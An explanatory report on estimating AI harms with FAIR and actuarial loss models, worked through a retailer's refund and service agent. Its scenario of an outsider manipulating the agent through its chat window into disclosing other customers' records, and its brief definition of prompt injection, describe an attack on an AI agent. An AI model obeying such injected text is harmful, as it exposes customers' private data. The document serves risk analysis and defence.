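# Estimating AI harms with cyber risk methods: FAIR and actuarial loss models

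## What cyber risk quantification is and why it is applied to AI

Cyber risk quantification means expressing the risk from computer systems in money. An analyst estimates how often losses will happen and how much each will cost, then combines the two to forecast a year's losses. Companies use these forecasts to decide how much to spend on security, and insurers use similar ones to set prices. Researchers and risk managers now apply the same methods to artificial intelligence.

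If a retailer lets an AI agent approve refunds, its finance director will want to know how much the agent will cost the company in a bad year, as will an insurer considering covering the retailer. They can't work this out from the agent's error rate alone. If one refund in a thousand is a mistake, the expense could be trivial, or a fraud ring might have found a way to trick the agent and be repeating it all weekend.

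### From two numbers to a bad year

Suppose the retailer expects two serious incidents a decade, at $1 million each. Each is a loss event: an occurrence that somebody can count and that costs a named party something. The loss event frequency is then 0.2 a year, and the loss magnitude (actuaries say severity) is $1 million. Multiplying them gives the expected annual loss:

0.2 events a year × $1,000,000 an event = $200,000 a year

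Multiplying frequency by magnitude is valid as long as the two are independent, so that years with more incidents don't also tend to have costlier ones.

No actual year will cost $200,000, though. Most years will cost nothing and a few will cost a million or more. To get at the bad years, the analyst has to assume something about how incidents fall across time. The usual starting assumption is that they arrive independently at a steady average rate, which leads to the Poisson distribution:

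P(n events in a year) = e^(−0.2) × 0.2^n / n!

That gives an 82% chance of no incident in a year, a 16% chance of exactly one, and a little under a 2% chance of two or more. So the retailer has roughly an 18% chance of losing at least $1 million next year, and should expect to lose $2 million or more about one year in 57.

A loss exceedance curve plots this kind of result, showing the probability that a year's losses will exceed a given amount. The retailer's curve falls in steps because every incident costs the same. If the cost varied between incidents, the curve would be smooth. The Open Group, an industry consortium that publishes technical standards, gives the example of a firm with a 10% chance of losing more than $1 million in a year.

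The curve is worth the effort because very different companies can have the same average loss. All three rows below average $200,000 a year under the same Poisson assumption.

| Pattern of losses | Chance of losing over $500,000 in a year | Over $1.5 million | Over $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 events a year at $1,000 | practically none | practically none | practically none |
| 2 events a decade at $1 million | 18% | 1.8% | practically none |
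| 1 event a century at $20 million | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The company in the top row can treat its losses as a running cost, while the one in the bottom row will probably lose nothing for decades and may then go bankrupt. Information systems tend to produce many small losses and a remote chance of a huge one, which statisticians call a heavy tail. An average alone is therefore a poor guide to these losses.

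### What an insurer takes on

In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Sasha Romanosky defines cyber insurance as cover for losses that occur when a firm's computer systems are attacked or malfunction. The firm pays a premium for cover over a set period. After a loss, the firm pays the first part itself (the deductible), and the insurer pays the rest up to a maximum (the policy limit).

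If the retailer's policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $750,000 limit, the retailer pays the first $100,000 of a $1 million loss, the insurer pays the next $750,000, and the retailer pays the remaining $150,000. If the limit applies to each event separately, the insurer should expect to pay 0.2 × $750,000, or $150,000 a year. If the limit is an aggregate one, covering the whole year, the insurer should expect to pay about $136,000, because the first incident uses up the limit and the insurer pays nothing for a second.

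The premium must at least cover that expected payout, and the insurer adds an amount for expenses and for the capital it must hold against bad years. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) point out in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* that an insurer needs the whole loss distribution to set that capital.

Cyber insurance policies offer two kinds of cover. According to *Cyber Insurance*, the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) guidance for small businesses, first-party cover typically pays the firm's own costs of restoring data, notifying customers and investigating the breach, as well as income lost while systems are down. Third-party cover pays for settlements and litigation when outsiders bring claims against the firm. Despite its name, it protects the firm, and someone who is harmed but never brings a claim gets nothing from it. The FTC lists fines under first-party cover, but Böhme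 and colleagues note that many jurisdictions forbid insuring against regulatory fines.

### Judgement and records

The arithmetic is easy once somebody has a frequency and a magnitude. Two traditions have grown up around getting them.

Jack Jones began work on FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) in 2001 at the insurer Nationwide, according to Kutler's *A VaR Standard for Cyber and Operational Risk*. Jones was the company's chief information security officer, and an executive had asked him how much risk, in dollars, his budget would remove. In an interview for the FAIR Institute's *State of the FAIR Movement* (2024), he recalls consulting a dictionary that afternoon, defining risk as "exposure to loss", splitting it into frequency and magnitude, and then splitting those further.

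A FAIR analyst writes down a specific loss scenario, breaks it into factors, and estimates each factor as a range wide enough to contain the true value nine times out of ten. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each set of draws simulates one year of losses, and the simulated years together form the loss exceedance curve.

The Open Group turned Jones's taxonomy into an open standard in 2009 and added a standard for the analysis in 2013. Large companies, notably banks, are the main users. When Jones launched the FAIR Institute in 2016, its board included executives from Bank of America, Fannie Mae, Northern Trust and the reinsurer RGA. INFORMS, an operations research society, put adoption at 40% of the Fortune 1000 in its announcement of a talk Jones gave in 2021, but that figure is promotional. As evidence that FAIR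 is useful, Jones says his team at Nationwide cut its list of "high risk" issues by a factor of ten. This is good evidence that the method changed what people worked on, but not that the dollar figures were right.

Actuaries instead start with recorded losses. They compare the number of past claims with the number of policies in force, fit statistical distributions to claim counts and amounts, and use these to project future losses. Insurers use this approach, which works best when claims are plentiful and conditions change slowly.

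Cyber insurers have limited data for estimating future losses. Böhme and colleagues report that the market had few claims in the 1990s, which insurers took as a sign that losses might be accumulating toward a single "cyber hurricane". Reinsurers, who insure the insurers, withdrew from cyber risk in the early 2000s. Deductibles and underreporting still keep many losses out of the data, and technology changes so quickly that old claims may be a poor guide to future ones. Romanosky and colleagues examined insurers' rate schedules and found that many policies used a simple flat rate, while others took account of the customer's revenue, industry and security practices. Schneier (2017) excerpts this research in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*.

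FAIR and actuarial modeling are closer in practice than their origins suggest. The Open Group tells FAIR analysts to estimate frequency directly from past events when they have that data, and Böhme and colleagues suggest that actuaries with few data points will need statistical methods that incorporate expert opinion.

### Why AI risk managers want figures

The common alternative to quantification is a coloured grid, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Suppose the grid draws the line between "low" and "medium" likelihood at a 10% annual chance and counts any loss above $1 million as "high" impact. A risk with an 11% chance of a $1.1 million loss has medium likelihood and high impact, so it is coloured red. A risk with a 9% chance of a $9 million loss has low likelihood and high impact, so it is coloured amber. Yet the amber risk has an expected annual loss of $810,000,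 compared with $121,000 for the red one.

Qualitative ratings can rank risks backwards even when the numbers aren't carefully chosen to produce that result. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives artificial and real examples, including one about fuel leaks rated on a US military scale. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* makes the same point about bioterrorism agents and adds that a qualitative ranking can hide when one risk is orders of magnitude bigger than the rest.

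Colour ratings also can't be added up, so three ambers and a red don't show whether a $60,000-a-year fraud filter is worth buying. When losses are estimated in money, a short calculation can show this. If the filter halves the retailer's incidents, from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, it saves $100,000 a year on average, which is more than its price. That result depends on the assumption that the filter halves incidents, and Jones himself says that companies have plenty of data about their safeguards, but usually not the data an analyst needs.

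Executives also want to see AI risks alongside their other risks. In October 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, opened for comment a draft guide called *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), which recommends incorporating registers of technology risks into a profile of the whole enterprise. The agency's bulletin, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence" among the relevant fields, with privacy and supply chains. It describes expressing risks in mission and reputational terms as well as financial ones.

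Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of large-scale risk but leave the method largely undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for the "state of the art", but there is no agreement on what that is. FAIR is an obvious candidate, and Jackson and colleagues call it the most mature attempt so far to bring actuarial-style figures to cyber risk.

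But they doubt that it carries over intact. Frameworks like FAIR were developed around human attackers with fairly stable habits, and they have no good way to handle an AI system that is itself the attacker, or capabilities that change quickly. Jones, by contrast, thinks FAIR suits any adverse scenario, including a poisoned model or a hallucination, provided that the analyst scopes it carefully. Both views can be right. Jones has a point about the structure, since multiplying frequency by magnitude works for any cause of loss, but the objection is to the numbers that go into it, which careful scoping doesn't supply.

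### Risks that nobody has measured

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In its opening chapter, *Framing Risk*, NIST defines risk much as FAIR does, by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk".

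If nobody can estimate a risk, its cell in the spreadsheet stays empty, and the sum treats it as zero. The total is then too low but still looks complete, so a careful analyst lists the unmeasured risks next to it.

NIST gives several reasons why AI risks are hard to measure. A company that builds on another firm's model may not learn how that firm measured its risks, or may find that the measures don't match its own. Laboratory results may not hold in real use, and a risk that is latent early in a system's life can grow later. People can game the metrics. Measurement also needs a human baseline. The retailer's clerks approved bad refunds too, so the fair cost of the agent is the difference between its losses and theirs, and few companies kept records of human losses with this comparison in mind.

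NIST also does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. The retailer can calculate an 18% chance of losing a million dollars in a year, but it decides whether to accept that risk, subject to legal requirements.

NIST is revising the framework. It reports that the White House told it, in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those instructions do not affect the passage on measurement.

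### What the methods presuppose

The methods need an event that someone can count, whether the numbers come from judgement or from claims. The Open Group makes identifying that event the first step of any analysis, and it is harder than it sounds. Jones says that nearly all security staff, if asked how often their company faces phishing, will answer hundreds or thousands of times a day, because they are counting emails. He would count campaigns, which are far fewer. The refund agent raises the same problem. If a single flaw lets through a thousand bad refunds of $1,000 each, the retailer can record one event or a thousand. The expected annual loss is $200,000 either way, but recording one event puts the retailer in the middle row of the table above, while recording a thousand puts it in the top row, where bad years no longer appear. The middle row is the right one because the thousand refunds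 share a cause and arrive together.

An analyst must also specify whose loss is being measured. The Open Group measures risk from the standpoint of the party that bears the economic loss, which it calls the primary stakeholder. In its example of a breach at a payment processor, customers suffer credit fraud, and that harm becomes part of the processor's analysis when they demand relief or sue. Similarly, an insurer pays on a claim from a policyholder.

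FAIR analysts express every loss as an amount of money, which is natural for lost sales or legal fees but much less so for an injury or humiliation.

Finally, both methods work only if the future resembles the past. Actuaries rely on this openly. FAIR analysts also rely on it, though less visibly, because the experts who supply their ranges learned what is plausible from past events. The retailer expects two incidents in a decade, but it may well replace the model behind its refund agent several times in that period, and each replacement makes the earlier record a little less relevant.

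Three kinds of AI harm test these conditions. The first is harm to people outside the firm, such as a job applicant whom a screening model wrongly rejects and who never learns why. The second is harm spread across many people, each of whom loses a few dollars or minutes and has little reason to complain. The third is catastrophe with no loss history, such as an AI-assisted attack larger than any that insurers have paid for.

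## Running a FAIR analysis on an AI deployment

The Open Group defines FAIR's terms in *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* and describes its procedure in *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*. The current versions of both date from November 2021. The retailer's refund figures left out the risk that somebody tricks its AI service agent into disclosing other customers' records. The retailer can use the two standards to analyze that risk.

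### The factor tree

The Open Group defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The rest of FAIR breaks those two quantities into parts:

- Risk
  - Loss event frequency
    - Threat event frequency
      - Contact frequency
      - Probability of action
    - Susceptibility
      - Threat capability
      - Resistance strength
  - Loss magnitude
    - Primary loss
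    - Secondary loss
      - Secondary loss event frequency
      - Secondary loss magnitude

Threat event frequency is how often a threat agent acts against an asset in a given period, including failed attempts. A threat agent is anything that can harm the asset, which here is the customer database. The analyst can split threat event frequency into contact frequency, which is how often threat agents reach the asset, and the probability that they then act.

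Susceptibility is "the probability that a Threat Event will become a Loss Event". The Open Group's main word for this is still vulnerability, with susceptibility as a synonym, while the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) uses susceptibility throughout. Multiplying the two factors gives the number of losses to expect:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

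An analyst who has counts of attempts and losses can estimate susceptibility directly, as the share of attempts that succeed. Otherwise, the analyst can compare threat capability with resistance strength, expressed as percentiles of the attacker population. If the retailer's attackers range evenly from the 50th to the 90th percentile, and its safeguards stop everyone below the 80th, a quarter of attempts will succeed. But nobody has a percentile scale for people who trick chatbots, and The Open Group concedes that security controls have no unit of strength as well defined as the one for rope. It's more practical to attack the agent in realistic tests and count the successes.

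On the cost side, primary loss comes directly from the event. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of other people, such as customers who sue or regulators who impose a fine. Secondary loss event frequency is, despite its name, a probability: the share of loss events that provoke such a reaction. The average cost of an event is therefore:

average loss magnitude = average primary loss + (probability of secondary loss × average secondary loss)

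The Open Group sorts both kinds of loss into six forms.

| Form of loss | Example after a leak of customer records |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Staff answer chats by hand while the agent is offline |
| Response | The retailer pays investigators and writes to customers |
| Replacement | Engineers rebuild the agent's link to the database |
| Fines and judgments | A regulator imposes a penalty, or customers win a settlement |
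| Competitive advantage | A rival learns what the retailer's best customers buy |
| Reputation | Shoppers go elsewhere |

Lost productivity and replacement costs are usually primary losses. Fines, lost competitive advantage and lost reputation are usually secondary, and response costs can be either. All six are losses to the retailer, not to its customers.

### Scoping the scenario and eliciting ranges

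The analyst begins by describing in one sentence how the loss would happen. For the retailer, the analyst might write, "An outsider manipulates the service agent through its chat window, the agent discloses other customers' records, and the retailer pays for the response and any claims."

A leak caused by an employee pasting the same records into a public chatbot needs a separate analysis, because it happens at a different rate and different safeguards prevent it. An attack that takes the agent offline also needs its own analysis, because an outage and a leak have very different costs.

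The Open Group advises analysts to work as high up the tree as their data allow. A retailer with several past leaks could estimate their frequency directly, but this one has had none, so it moves down a level and estimates attempts and susceptibility separately. Going further down, to contact frequency and probability of action, would require more guesses with no better evidence for them.

For each factor, the analyst asks the estimator for a low, a most likely and a high value. The low and high values bound a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value falls beyond each end. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so The Open Group borrows a calibration technique from Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *How to Measure Anything*. The estimator starts with an absurdly wide range, narrows it, and then imagines choosing between two bets. If the range for next year's attempts is 2 to 20,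 one bet pays $1,000 if the actual number falls in that range, and the other pays $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An estimator who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

Suppose the retailer's staff arrive at the following figures, which are purely illustrative.

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High | PERT mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat events a year | 2 | 6 | 20 | 7.67 |
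| Susceptibility | 2% | 5% | 15% | 6.17% |
| Primary loss | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1 million | $308,000 |
| Secondary loss, in 30% of loss events | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $2.35 million |

### From ranges to a curve

PERT is a project-planning technique from 1958. FAIR analysts often use the distribution named after it, which turns three estimates into a smooth hump that starts at the low value, peaks at the most likely one and ends at the high one. Technically it is a beta distribution, stretched to fit between low and high, with these shape parameters:

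α = 1 + 4 × (most likely − low) / (high − low)

β = 1 + 4 × (high − most likely) / (high − low)

Its mean is (low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6, which produces the last column of the table. The retailer's expected annual loss follows:

7.67 attempts × 6.17% = 0.47 leaks a year

$308,000 + 30% × $2.35 million = $1.01 million a leak

0.47 × $1.01 million = $0.48 million a year

Multiplying the most likely values instead gives 0.3 leaks a year at $500,000 each, or $0.15 million a year, which is less than a third of the PERT result.

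The gap arises because each range stretches much further above its most likely value than below it, which pulls the mean upward. The mean number of attempts is 1.28 times the most likely number, the mean susceptibility is 1.23 times the most likely one, and the mean cost of a leak is 2.03 times the cost at the most likely values. Multiplied together, these ratios make the average 3.2 times as large. Secondary loss contributes the most, because its high value is $9 million above the most likely one and its low value is only $0.9 million below.

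The most likely loss for a year is zero, not $0.15 million, as a Monte Carlo simulation shows. For each simulated year, the computer draws an attempt rate and a susceptibility from their PERT distributions and multiplies them to get an average number of leaks. It then draws the actual number of leaks from a Poisson distribution with that average. For each leak, it draws a primary loss and, with 30% probability, a secondary loss. It adds up the year's losses and repeats the process many thousands of times. The retailer's loss exceedance curve is approximately as follows.

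| Loss in a year | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| Zero | 36% |
| $500,000 | 18% |
| $1 million | 12% |
| $3 million | 5–6% |
| $5 million | 2% |

Whether a 12% chance of losing over $1 million is acceptable depends on the retailer's capacity for loss and its tolerance for loss, which The Open Group treats separately. Capacity is how much the retailer could lose and stay solvent. Tolerance is how much its managers are willing to risk, which may be far less.

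The last stage is to test safeguards by changing the inputs. If an identity check halved susceptibility, it would reduce the average annual loss by $0.24 million and cut the chance of losing at least $5 million in a year from about 2% to about 1%. Suppose a cap on how many records the agent can retrieve would instead lower the high estimate for secondary loss from $10 million to $3 million. The cap would reduce the average annual loss by less, about $0.17 million, but it would practically rule out a loss of $5 million or more in a year. A retailer worried about survival might reasonably adopt the cap first.

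The Open Group also recommends two warning labels for low risks: "fragile" if a single safeguard keeps the risk low, and "unstable" if it is low only because few people have tried to cause the loss. The risk from a newly launched AI agent could easily be "unstable".

### How the choice of distribution changes the answer

Losses can fall outside the ranges that FAIR analysts elicit, but PERT treats the ends of a range as absolute limits. The retailer's estimators allowed a 5% chance that a secondary loss would exceed $10 million. A PERT distribution with $10 million as its upper end rules out such a loss and puts only about one secondary loss in a thousand above $8 million.

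The Open Group doesn't require PERT. It suggests a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, when the analyst knows that losses may have a fat tail. Suppose the retailer fits a lognormal to secondary loss, with 5% of losses below $100,000 and 5% above $10 million. The expected annual loss rises only from $0.48 million to $0.52 million, but the chance of losing more than $10 million in a year rises from under 0.1% to about 0.8%.

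The choice of distribution also changes the average. *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, from the US government's audit agency, GAO, models construction delays with triangular distributions, whose mean is (low + most likely + high) / 3. Applying that formula to all four of the retailer's ranges gives an expected annual loss of $1.04 million, more than double the PERT figure, even though the estimators' opinions haven't changed. Anyone relying on a FAIR result should therefore ask which distribution produced it, especially since the FAIR Institute leaves the choice to the analyst.

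### The FAIR Institute's AI playbook

FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* applies this procedure to generative AI under the name FAIR-AIR. Jacqueline Lebo of Safe Security, a risk software company, wrote it. The playbook has five steps:

1. Recognise which sources of generative AI risk apply.
2. Write loss scenarios for each, naming the threat, the asset and the effect.
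3. Quantify the scenarios with FAIR, using internal or industry data.
4. Find what drives the largest risks and prioritise treatments.
5. Compare the treatment options and decide.

The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk*, a summary of a 2023 conference session, describes the five sources in the opening step more plainly. Staff may use AI tools without the organisation's knowledge, which the institute calls shadow AI. The organisation may build its own foundation model, host a model itself, or use one that a third party hosts. Attackers may also use language models against it. The retailer's agent falls under third-party hosting if it runs on another company's model, and the retailer's worry about staff pasting records into a chatbot falls under shadow AI.

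FAIR-AIR is mostly a guide to finding scenarios, and the arithmetic is the same as in FAIR. Brandon Sloane, who managed AI security risk at Meta, told the conference there was "nothing different here" about supporting decisions at each stage of an AI product, apart from identifying the new risks and the safeguards they need. He compared the choice between hosting a model and renting one to the choices companies had already made about cloud computing.

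The playbook's sample result is a 5% probability that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, causing $5 million of losses. This implies an expected annual loss of $250,000, but the analysis is incomplete because it gives a single figure for the size of the loss, where The Open Group requires a distribution. A reader can't tell whether $5 million is the average or the worst case, and the right amount to spend on prevention depends on which it is.

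The FAIR Institute's later guidance, *Navigating the New Frontier*, covers AI vendors and identifies three threats that ordinary vendor questionnaires miss. The first is prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes an agent ignore its instructions. The second is model inversion, in which an attacker queries a model to reconstruct its training data. The institute groups this with membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in that data. The third is "stochastic failure", which means sporadic false or biased outputs that can occur without an attacker.

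The guidance also lists costs that a general cyber analysis might leave out, such as the engineering work of removing a compromised model or the research spending behind leaked training data. To save effort, it sorts vendors into three tiers. Language model providers and AI security infrastructure get the closest scrutiny, including adversarial testing and real-time monitoring. Business software with built-in AI, such as customer management or hiring tools, gets bias audits and checks on privacy and human oversight. AI assistants in office software get basic checks on access and data handling. The tiers help a company decide which vendors to examine first, but they don't supply the frequencies that FAIR needs.

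Those frequencies may not stay valid for long, either. Sanna and Antukh argue in *Your Vendors Are Now Thinking* that even quantified vendor assessments go out of date, because companies do them periodically while AI systems keep changing. They recommend continuous, automated assessment. Sanna is president of Safe Security, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the problem is real, because a new model makes old test results and loss records less relevant.

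### When nobody is attacking

Suppose the agent tells a customer that the retailer refunds any item within a year, but no such policy exists. FAIR can accommodate this. The FAIR Institute allows threat agents to be technological and to act by accident, and The Open Group's threat events include "failure", where somebody gives the right command but the system doesn't perform as intended. However, most of FAIR's factors need new definitions for this case.

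| Factor | Someone tricks the agent | The agent invents a refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Threat agent | An outsider | The service agent itself |
| Contact | The outsider reaches the agent | A customer asks about refunds |
| Probability of action | The outsider decides to attack | The agent gives a false answer |
| Susceptibility | The agent discloses records | No check catches the answer, and the retailer has to pay |
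| Capability against resistance | Attackers' skill against safeguards | No useful equivalent |

The Open Group treats probability of action as a calculation by the threat agent, who weighs the value of the target against the effort and the risk of getting caught. A language model that produces a false answer makes no such calculation, so the analysis uses its error rate instead. The percentile comparison also doesn't apply, because there is no population of attackers to rank.

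What replaces them is exposure, the quantity that losses are counted against. Suppose the agent handles 400,000 refund questions a year, invents a policy in one answer out of 2,000, and the retailer ends up paying $150 in a tenth of those cases. These figures are again illustrative:

400,000 × 1/2,000 × 10% × $150 = $3,000 a year

That is trivial, but it assumes that errors occur independently. A faulty update could make the agent promise the same nonexistent refund to everyone who asks over a weekend. If 2,000 customers hear the promise and half of them successfully claim $150, the retailer pays $150,000. This needs its own scenario, with the faulty update as a single event, because the everyday error rate doesn't show how often such updates happen.

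Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 reported AI incidents from May to November 2025 and classed 27% as unreliable outputs and 61% as misuse. An analyst can't use those percentages as frequencies, because nobody knows how many AI systems were running without incident. Huwyler also points out that standard vulnerability databases don't record how often models hallucinate or produce biased results. Drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, is even harder to fit into FAIR, because it has no obvious moment when an event occurs.

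Even a single bad output can be hard to count. At the 2023 conference, Sloane asked whether an AI's joke that some people find offensive is a loss event for every person who sees it. He called this "an open question for the FAIR community". The Open Group's rules offer a partial answer, since a loss must be something the firm can observe and put a price on. The retailer could therefore count a complaint, a refund or a lost contract, but not a customer who is wrongly told that a refund is impossible, believes it and goes away.

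### Independence between the factors

The Open Group assumes that FAIR's factors are "independently identically distributed". They can't have identical distributions, since some are counts and others are dollars, so independence is the part that matters. It would mean that attacks are no more likely to succeed in a year with many attacks than in any other year.

For AI agents that seems doubtful. When somebody posts a working trick online, more people try it and more of them succeed. The average of two quantities multiplied together is:

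average of (A × B) = average A × average B + correlation × spread of A × spread of B

where "spread" means standard deviation. For the retailer's PERT distributions, the spreads are 3.16 attempts and 2.29 percentage points. With perfect correlation, expected leaks would rise from 0.47 to about 0.55 a year, and the expected annual loss from $0.48 million to $0.55 million. An error of 15% in the average is tolerable given how rough the inputs are.

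The estimate for bad years is a bigger concern. The Open Group also models the six forms of loss as independent of one another, although it notes that losses grow with the number of records involved. A leak of a million records raises notification costs, legal claims and lost business all at once. Drawing each cost independently still gives the right average total, but a low draw for one cost will often offset a high draw for another, so the worst years will look milder than they should. The retailer can avoid this by first drawing the number of records in a leak and then calculating each cost from it.

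### Guesses, trained and untrained

Bankers made a blunter objection before the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018. In *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net article from that time, JP Morgan's chief information security officer, Rohan Amin, calls modelling the expected loss from a cyber event "at best, a guess". An unnamed risk manager adds that safeguards and losses have a non-linear relationship, because a bank's defences are only as strong as their weakest point. For example, one employee who switches off the antivirus software to open an attachment can undo an expensive security programme.

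The retailer's result depends heavily on one guess. The $10 million high estimate for secondary loss accounts for about half of the $0.48 million expected annual loss, but nobody at the retailer has seen such a loss. If the estimator had chosen $5 million instead, the expected annual loss would have been $0.36 million.

FAIR's main defence against bad guesses is calibration training. The Open Group says people can learn calibration, but cites no trials. The psychological research is mildly encouraging. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback. The volunteers improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen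 and colleagues found that less than an hour of training made geopolitical forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group.

Neither experiment involved security staff estimating losses. Both also used questions whose answers arrived soon enough to score, and the retailer has no such questions. It expects roughly one leak every two years, so it would wait about two decades for ten. Even then, a perfectly calibrated estimator's ranges would contain seven or fewer of the ten true values about 7% of the time. Training probably leads people to give wider ranges that better reflect their uncertainty, but it can't teach them how large a regulator's first fine for a leaking AI agent will be.

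### Ranges against colours

Jones, FAIR's creator, and Hubbard would reply that the retailer has to decide anyway, and that an explicit range is a better basis for the decision than a colour rating. The Open Group points out that scarce data is a problem for every method. A security manager who rates the leak "high" is also guessing its frequency and cost, but nobody else can see or correct the guess.

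On an ordinal scale, a severity score of 5 isn't necessarily five times as bad as a 1, so multiplying scores produces meaningless numbers. Ranges can also straddle the scale's bands. An estimate of 15–35%, for example, doesn't fit within either 1–20% or 21–40%.

Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common events tend to cause small losses and rare events large ones, the ratings can be worse than random. For example, on a grid that divides likelihood at 50% and loss at $500,000, a 40% chance of losing $350,000 is low on both scales and is rated green. A 65% chance of losing $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $650,000 are each high on one scale and are rated amber. Yet the green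 risk has an expected loss of $140,000, more than twice that of either amber risk. Cyber losses are close to this negatively correlated pattern, with many small incidents and occasional huge ones.

Cox argues that a risk matrix destroys information even when its inputs are perfect. That's a strong reason to prefer numbers, but it doesn't make a guessed number accurate. Advocates of FAIR have a stronger case when they show that a decision stays the same across the competing guesses. The Open Group suggests that analysts who can't agree on an input should run the analysis both ways. If the retailer's staff are split between $5 million and $10 million for the worst secondary loss, the identity check saves either $180,000 or $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it is worth buying in both cases, so they don't need to settle the disagreement. At $200,000, the decision depends on which estimate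 they use, so they would need better evidence about the worst secondary loss.

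## Fitting loss models to breach and insurance claims data

The retailer's staff disagreed about the worst case because none of them had ever seen a leak. An insurer that covers a thousand retailers has received many claims, and its actuaries can use them to estimate how many it will receive next year and how much they will cost.

### The collective risk model

Actuaries usually start with the collective risk model. A year's total loss, S, is the sum of N events with costs X₁, X₂ and so on, where both the number of events and their costs are random:

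S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The actuaries assume that every cost comes from the same distribution, and that the costs are independent of one another and of the number of events. The average and variance of the year's loss are then:

E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]²

The top formula is frequency times magnitude. The variance has two terms because both the number of events and the cost of each event vary. If exactly n events happened every year, only their costs would vary, and the variance of the total would be n × Var(X). Averaging that over n gives E[N] × Var(X). If every event cost exactly E[X], only the number of events would vary, and the variance of the total would be Var(N) × E[X]².

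Suppose the insurer's thousand policies produce 50 claims a year on average, and the claims average $200,000 with a standard deviation of $1 million. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, its variance is also 50, so in millions of dollars:

Var(S) = 50 × 1² + 50 × 0.2² = 52

The standard deviation is the square root of that, or $7.2 million. Nearly all of it comes from the variation in claim sizes.

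For a single retailer, the same arithmetic gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year and a standard deviation of $228,000, which is 23 times as large. For the whole pool, the standard deviation is 0.72 times the expected loss. Insurance relies on this reduction, which depends on the claims being independent. They are not independent in an event like NotPetya, the malware that hit companies around the world in 2017, because it produces many claims at once.

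### Choosing distributions for counts and costs

Real claims tend to bunch together more than a Poisson distribution allows, so actuaries often use the negative binomial distribution, which lets the Poisson rate vary. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where μ is the mean and the rate varies more when k is smaller. With k = 5, the variance of the insurer's claim count rises from 50 to 550, and the standard deviation of its annual loss rises from $7.2 million to $8.5 million.

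Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, fitted Poisson and negative binomial distributions to the number of data breaches made public in the United States each day from 2005 to 2015. The negative binomial fitted almost perfectly and the Poisson very badly. They suggest this is because breach rates differ between organisations, but also because companies may save their announcements for Fridays and the days before holidays. Such delays would greatly affect daily counts but would barely change an annual premium.

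Analysts usually start by modeling costs with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. This distribution tends to arise when a quantity is the product of several others. For example, the cost of a breach can be estimated by multiplying the number of customers, the share affected and the expense of dealing with each affected customer.

A lognormal that fits ordinary claims well can still be badly wrong about the largest ones. Actuaries therefore often fit a separate distribution, the generalised Pareto, to losses above some high threshold u:

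P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A theorem justifies this form by showing that, for a very wide range of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow it, whatever the smaller losses look like. The threshold is hard to choose. If it's too low, ordinary claims distort the tail, and if it's too high, hardly any claims are left to fit.

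### From the fitted model to a premium

An actuary gets from claims records to a price in roughly six steps:

1. Adjust old claims for inflation and for costs that are still coming in.
2. Divide the number of claims by the exposure, usually policy-years, to get a frequency for each kind of customer.
3. Fit the count and cost distributions, and check them against claims held back from the fitting.
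4. Apply the policy's deductible and limit to every possible cost, to find the insurer's average payment per claim.
5. Multiply that payment by the frequency.
6. Simulate many years for the whole portfolio to find how much capital the insurer needs, then add the cost of that capital, expenses and profit.

If the average payment in the fourth step is $120,000 and the annual chance of a claim is 5%, the expected payout is $6,000 a policy. If capital costs another $1,000 and 30% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the premium is $7,000 / 0.7, or $10,000.

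The customer sees a simpler calculation. US insurers must file their rate schedules with state regulators, and *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) gives an example. A retailer with $50 million in revenue starts from a base rate of $5,225 for $1 million of liability cover. Choosing a $25,000 deductible multiplies the price by 0.95, to $4,964. Tripling the limit to $3 million multiplies the price by only 1.245, so this insurer apparently thought losses above $1 million were rare.

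### Why the tail matters

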